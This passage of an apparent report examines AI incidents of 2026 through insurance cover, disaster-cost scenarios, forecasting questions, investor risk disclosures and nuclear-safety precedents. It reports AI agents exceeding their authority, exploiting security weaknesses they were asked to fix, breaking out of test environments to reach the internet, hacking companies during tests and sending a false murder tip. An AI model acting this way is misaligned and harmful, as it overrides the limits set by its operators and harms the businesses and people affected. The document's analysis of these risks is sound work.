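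A few insurers sell cover for AI, but the limits are low. Munich Re offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models, which is 5% of the $1 billion in damage that would make an incident large. The head of Testudo, a specialist AI insurer, told *The Wall Street Journal* that the billions in cover the biggest developers want "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Anthropic similarly warns in the documents for its planned share sale that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Companies tend to err on the side of warning in such documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits by investors.

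Smaller businesses will have more choice from January 2027, when the insurer Cowbell plans to sell a policy for American firms that use AI agents, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. The policy will cover cases where an agent exceeds its authority or acts without the required approval. Buyers still need to read AI policies closely, because some cover only a named model used for a declared purpose, and others exclude systems whose workings the customer can't explain.

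### The cyber insurers' review

Cyber insurers began reviewing their policies after the agent incidents of summer 2026, even though those incidents had caused no reported damage. The main difficulty, according to Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*, is that most cyber policies are written for security events, such as a hacker's unauthorised access, but an agent can cause a loss using access its owner deliberately gave it. If a company asks an agent to fix security weaknesses and the agent exploits one instead, there may be no attacker and no break-in.

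Most insurers were clarifying how their existing wording applies to AI. QBE, for example, said that its cyber policies still cover an AI-related event that leads to a conventional cyber incident. Some industry executives were also discussing two narrower exclusions, one for failures of a single model that harm many organisations at once and another for costly decisions by an agent that was working as designed.

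None of these changes makes an incident less likely unless insurers also require or reward safer behaviour. Anaesthesia is a good precedent. Trout and colleagues describe how American malpractice insurers and anaesthetists pooled their claims records and used them to develop safer practices. The insurers cut premiums by 15–25% for doctors who adopted these practices. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Other medical advances probably contributed, but researchers could measure the fall because they knew how many patients there were and how many had died.

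### Where the $100 billion figure comes from

In July 2026, Trout and colleagues warned that an AI disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost the American economy several trillion dollars over five years. Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, calls this a scenario and not a forecast, which is more accurate than presenting it as an estimate of what an AI catastrophe would cost, as news reports often did.

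Trout and colleagues assume the $100 billion figure and argue that the wider losses would be much larger, because insurers would withdraw cover, businesses would stop adopting AI, regulators would react and investors would pull out. They rely on earlier studies of cyber disasters, some of which put the possible loss of output in the trillions, and on what happened after 11 September 2001. They don't calculate the effect of each of these reactions.

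The second comparison gives a much smaller figure. In 2026 prices, Trout and colleagues put the direct loss of life and property on 11 September at $56 billion and the total economic loss at about $150 billion, or 2.7 times as much. At the same ratio, $100 billion of direct damage would lead to a total loss of about $270 billion. A total loss of $3 trillion would require a ratio of 30. They note that the drag on the economy could have been considerably worse if the American government had not stepped in after the attacks. That could justify a higher ratio, but one eleven times as high would need much more evidence, and the case for it depends almost entirely on how closely an AI disaster would resemble the cyber scenarios.

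The scenario also has no assigned probability, so it can't be used to calculate an expected loss. If such a disaster had a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year, the expected direct loss would be $1 billion a year. At 1 in 10,000, it would be $10 million.

Another figure in the same work has a clearer method. The International Monetary Fund estimated that AI could raise American output by up to 5.4% over ten years, and scored the country's readiness for AI at 0.77 out of 1. Trout and colleagues compared scores of 0.71 and 0.79, assuming that the economic gain would change in proportion to the score. The difference was about $205 billion, which they describe as the value that depends on insurers doing their part. But they chose the two scores themselves, and a range half as wide would have given about half the value.

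According to Fortune (2025), Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance, audits and certification for AI agents. Three co-authors also work there, including a founder who was one of Anthropic's early employees. AIUC would benefit if businesses believed both that the danger was large and that insurance could manage it, so the assumptions behind these figures are worth checking. The other co-authors include staff of insurers, brokers, universities, Anthropic and OpenAI, although being listed as an author doesn't mean that someone endorses every claim. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports that some people in the industry consider the warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products.

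Governments could collect loss estimates from a wider group. An essay in AI Frontiers describes how the American terrorism insurance programme gives insurers an invented disaster, such as a bomb in a port, and asks what their total losses would be. The essay proposes a similar exercise for AI. CyberCube's *AI Catastrophe Risk* offers insurers six families of AI events for this kind of planning, though CyberCube has a commercial interest because it sells risk models. Such exercises could show which insurers are exposed to the same AI model, but someone would still have to judge how likely each disaster is.

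### Forecasts that depend on a disaster

Forecasters can say in advance how much an incident would change their minds. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 4% chance of some AI catastrophe this century and a 10% chance of a large incident before 2030. (These numbers are invented.) If the forecaster would raise the 4% to 13% after a large incident, the estimate must fall to 3% if none occurs:

0.1 × 13% + 0.9 × 3% = 4%

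Anyone who would become much more worried after a disaster should therefore become slightly less worried if the period passes without one.

For *Conditional Trees* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute looked for questions whose answers would change forecasts the most. It interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions) and produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, depending on the answers. On average, the questions that would be answered by 2030 were about nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting platforms.

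Even learning the answers to good forecasting questions may not bring people's risk estimates much closer together. FRI's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) studied 22 people with very different views. The concerned group's median estimate of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, while the sceptical group's was 0.12%. Together, they looked for questions, answerable by 2030, that would change their views the most. The answer to one of the best would be expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. These forecasts concern the survival of humanity, so they don't show how far a billion-dollar incident would change an insurer's estimate of the risk of another.

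Such a forecast also has to account for how governments and developers would respond. Suppose an incident would raise a forecaster's estimate from 4% to 12% if there were no response, but there is an even chance that governments and developers would then remove three quarters of the risk. The new estimate is the average of 12% and 3%, or 7.5%. Two forecasters could agree about what the incident revealed and still give different estimates because one is more confident that governments would reduce the risk.

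Questions on public forecasting platforms address AI disasters more directly, but each has its own rules on causation. The probabilities below date from early 2025, before the agent incidents of 2026, so they are useful mainly for comparing the rules.

| Platform and question | Probability in early 2025 | Rule on causation |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage before 2032 | 80% | The AI system must behave unexpectedly, and human orders or negligence must not be the cause |
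| Metaculus: at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage before 2032 | 25% | As above |
| Manifold: at least 1 million deaths or $100 billion in damage before 2030 | 32% | Human misuse of AI also counts |

The exclusion for negligence matters a lot because, in several of the incidents in this report, people gave AI agents too much access or failed to isolate them properly. A similar event that caused $1 billion in damage would count as a large incident in this report but might not count on Metaculus. Manifold also had a $1 billion question, which valued each death at $10 million and excluded falls in a company's share price caused by damage to its reputation.

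Some of the markets were too small to take seriously. In one Manifold series, where most markets had fewer than 15 traders, users once gave a 56% chance that AI would kill at least 10,000 people before 2029 and a 55% chance that it would kill at least 1,000. The second probability can't be lower than the first, because any death toll of at least 10,000 is also at least 1,000.

### What changed after the 2026 agent incidents

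Developers announced several responses to the incidents of 2026. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after its own researchers raised safety concerns. OpenAI said the model was much better at completing tasks, but it had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Anthropic said it was changing its training after one of its models sent a false murder tip in Philadelphia. In late September, six technology companies signed a voluntary agreement with the White House on internal controls and outside auditors.

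| Response | How it could reduce risk | What would show that it had |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying a release | Fewer people use the new model | Amount of use avoided, and the risk from the models people use instead |
| Changing a model's training | Fewer harmful actions per task | Old and new models' results on the same tasks |
| Voluntary agreement on controls | Companies find and fix faults earlier | Auditors' findings, and faults found before and after |

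A delay reduces exposure but doesn't make any existing model safer. The effect of the voluntary agreement depends on what happens to a company that breaks it. David Sacks, a member of a new White House task force on AI, suggested that insurers could help enforce it. If staff had reported a safety problem internally, an insurer might sometimes refuse to cover the company's directors. That would give directors a reason to fix problems, but it could also lead them to discourage staff from reporting any.

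Governments mainly asked for faster disclosure. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken too long to disclose the Medicare breach, which he made public 98 days after it happened. Trout and colleagues want governments to require companies to disclose severe AI incidents, as American regulators already do for cyberattacks. Faster disclosure helps victims and investigators, but it could raise the recorded number of incidents even as the true number falls.

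It is too early to say whether the number of incidents has fallen. Many of those discovered in September and October had happened between May and July, so a low count for autumn could just mean that nobody has found that season's incidents yet.

Developers could measure some of the change from their own records. In July, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins that it had found by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, or about one per 47,000. A two-thirds reduction would lower the rate to one in 141,000. By the rule of three, Anthropic would need about 423,000 comparable runs without a break-in to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen that far.

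Comparability matters because a misconfigured test environment had let the models reach the internet. If engineers have corrected the configuration, a clean record would show that the barrier works, but the models might still be trying to get past it. Counting those attempts would test the models themselves. In October, Anthropic reported that its model Mythos 5 had been very hard to turn away from an attack once it had begun, and said that its newer models were less likely to take such destructive actions. Comparing the old and new models' attempt rates on the same tests would measure the difference.

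One published measure of risk, the number of incidents per unit of AI use, fell by about 80% from 2023 to 2025. Trout and colleagues calculated it from public data on incidents and on how much people use advanced AI. Their index of incidents roughly doubled each year, while use grew about 4.5-fold each year. They warn that the data are too noisy, and cover too short a period, to support strong conclusions. The data also end before the 2026 incidents, so they can't show whether the responses to those incidents worked.

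### What companies tell investors

Risk disclosures are one way to see how companies respond to an incident. Companies that sell shares in the United States must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared 9,001 AI incidents with 18,229 filings from 328 companies. They sorted incidents and disclosures into the same 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or security weaknesses. For 1,901 of the incidents, they could check filings from before and after.

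| | Company had disclosed this type of risk before | Company had not |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed it afterwards | 845 (44.5%) | 99 (5.2%) |
| Did not disclose it afterwards | 7 (0.4%) | 950 (50.0%) |

In 1,049 cases, the company had not disclosed the type of risk involved before the incident. It did so afterwards in only 99 of those cases (about 9%). That figure may overstate the effect of incidents, because companies were adding AI risks to their filings anyway. The share of S&P 500 companies that named AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. Only 1% of incidents led a company to revise its text to mention the incident, and companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of incidents.

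Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to democratic processes. For example, Alphabet's filings covered the type of risk involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the type involved when changes to Google's search algorithms reduced traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. A harm to the public can easily cost the company nothing, and the law doesn't require companies to disclose risks that wouldn't matter to investors.

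The share of incidents that companies never disclosed depends partly on how closely a disclosure has to match an incident. It is 50% with 24 categories, 42% with seven broader ones, and 26% if a mention of any AI harm counts. A stricter test would raise it above 50%, since almost half of the valid matches relied on a general sentence about the company's AI. A language model did most of the sorting, but it agreed closely with a human coder on samples of both the incidents and the filings.

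More disclosure would not necessarily improve safety. Allmendinger and colleagues cite evidence that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include safety records in their financial filings. But they also cite research showing that companies' cybersecurity warnings became less predictive of later breaches after regulators issued guidance in 2011, because companies began giving warnings regardless of their actual risk. Unlike the mines' safety records, a general warning about AI need not reveal anything about a company's own systems.

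### Do incidents lead to safer systems?

An incident could lead people to prevent a worse one, to tolerate such events, or to give up something useful out of fear. Commercial nuclear power provides some evidence for all three.

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, American nuclear operators realised that they faced large uninsured losses of their own. Backed by their jointly owned insurer, they set up an institute to inspect plants, accredit operators and pool incident data. Safer plants paid lower premiums. Trout and colleagues write that serious incidents then declined sharply and that nuclear insurers came to keep more of the risk themselves, which suggests that the insurers believed in the improvement.

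It is harder to show that the accident caused the improvement. In Wheatley and colleagues' worldwide data, the accident rate was already falling in the 1970s, and the sharpest drop came after Chernobyl. Rose and Sweeting found little or no sign that the industry had learned from its accidents. Fukushima is evidence of tolerance, since the operator and the regulator had ignored signs of past tsunamis despite the industry's two earlier famous accidents.

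Trout and colleagues also warn that an AI accident could set adoption back by a decade, as they say happened to nuclear power after Three Mile Island and Fukushima. Whether that would be an overreaction depends on what people used instead. If a fatal crash led a city to ban Waymo's cars and people drove themselves, injuries would probably rise, because Waymo's rate of injury crashes is about 80% below the human benchmark. Keeping an unreliable agent away from a company's live database would do much less harm.

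The 2026 incidents don't yet show whether AI companies will learn from incidents or come to tolerate them. Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test, but those hacks happened in May, two months before the Hugging Face attack, so they don't show a failure to learn from it. The disclosure study is better evidence of tolerance because it compares what companies did before and after an incident, although it covers only what they told investors.

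The nuclear case suggests that companies are more likely to fix a fault when they expect to pay for the next accident. Under American law, private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of damage from a nuclear accident and the operators together cover about the next $13 billion, so each operator has a financial reason to care how safely the others run their plants. AI developers have no such arrangement, and the break-ins of summer 2026 cost their victims too little to create much financial pressure.

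Gabriel Weil, a law professor and one of Trout's co-authors, would increase punitive damages after a near-catastrophe. Suppose, to use invented figures, that an incident causes $1 million in damage but had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 billion. Ordinary compensation would be $1 million. Weil's approach could add $10 million, the expected loss from the disaster that didn't happen. The court would have to estimate the chance of disaster, and an estimate ten times too high would make the extra damages ten times too high.
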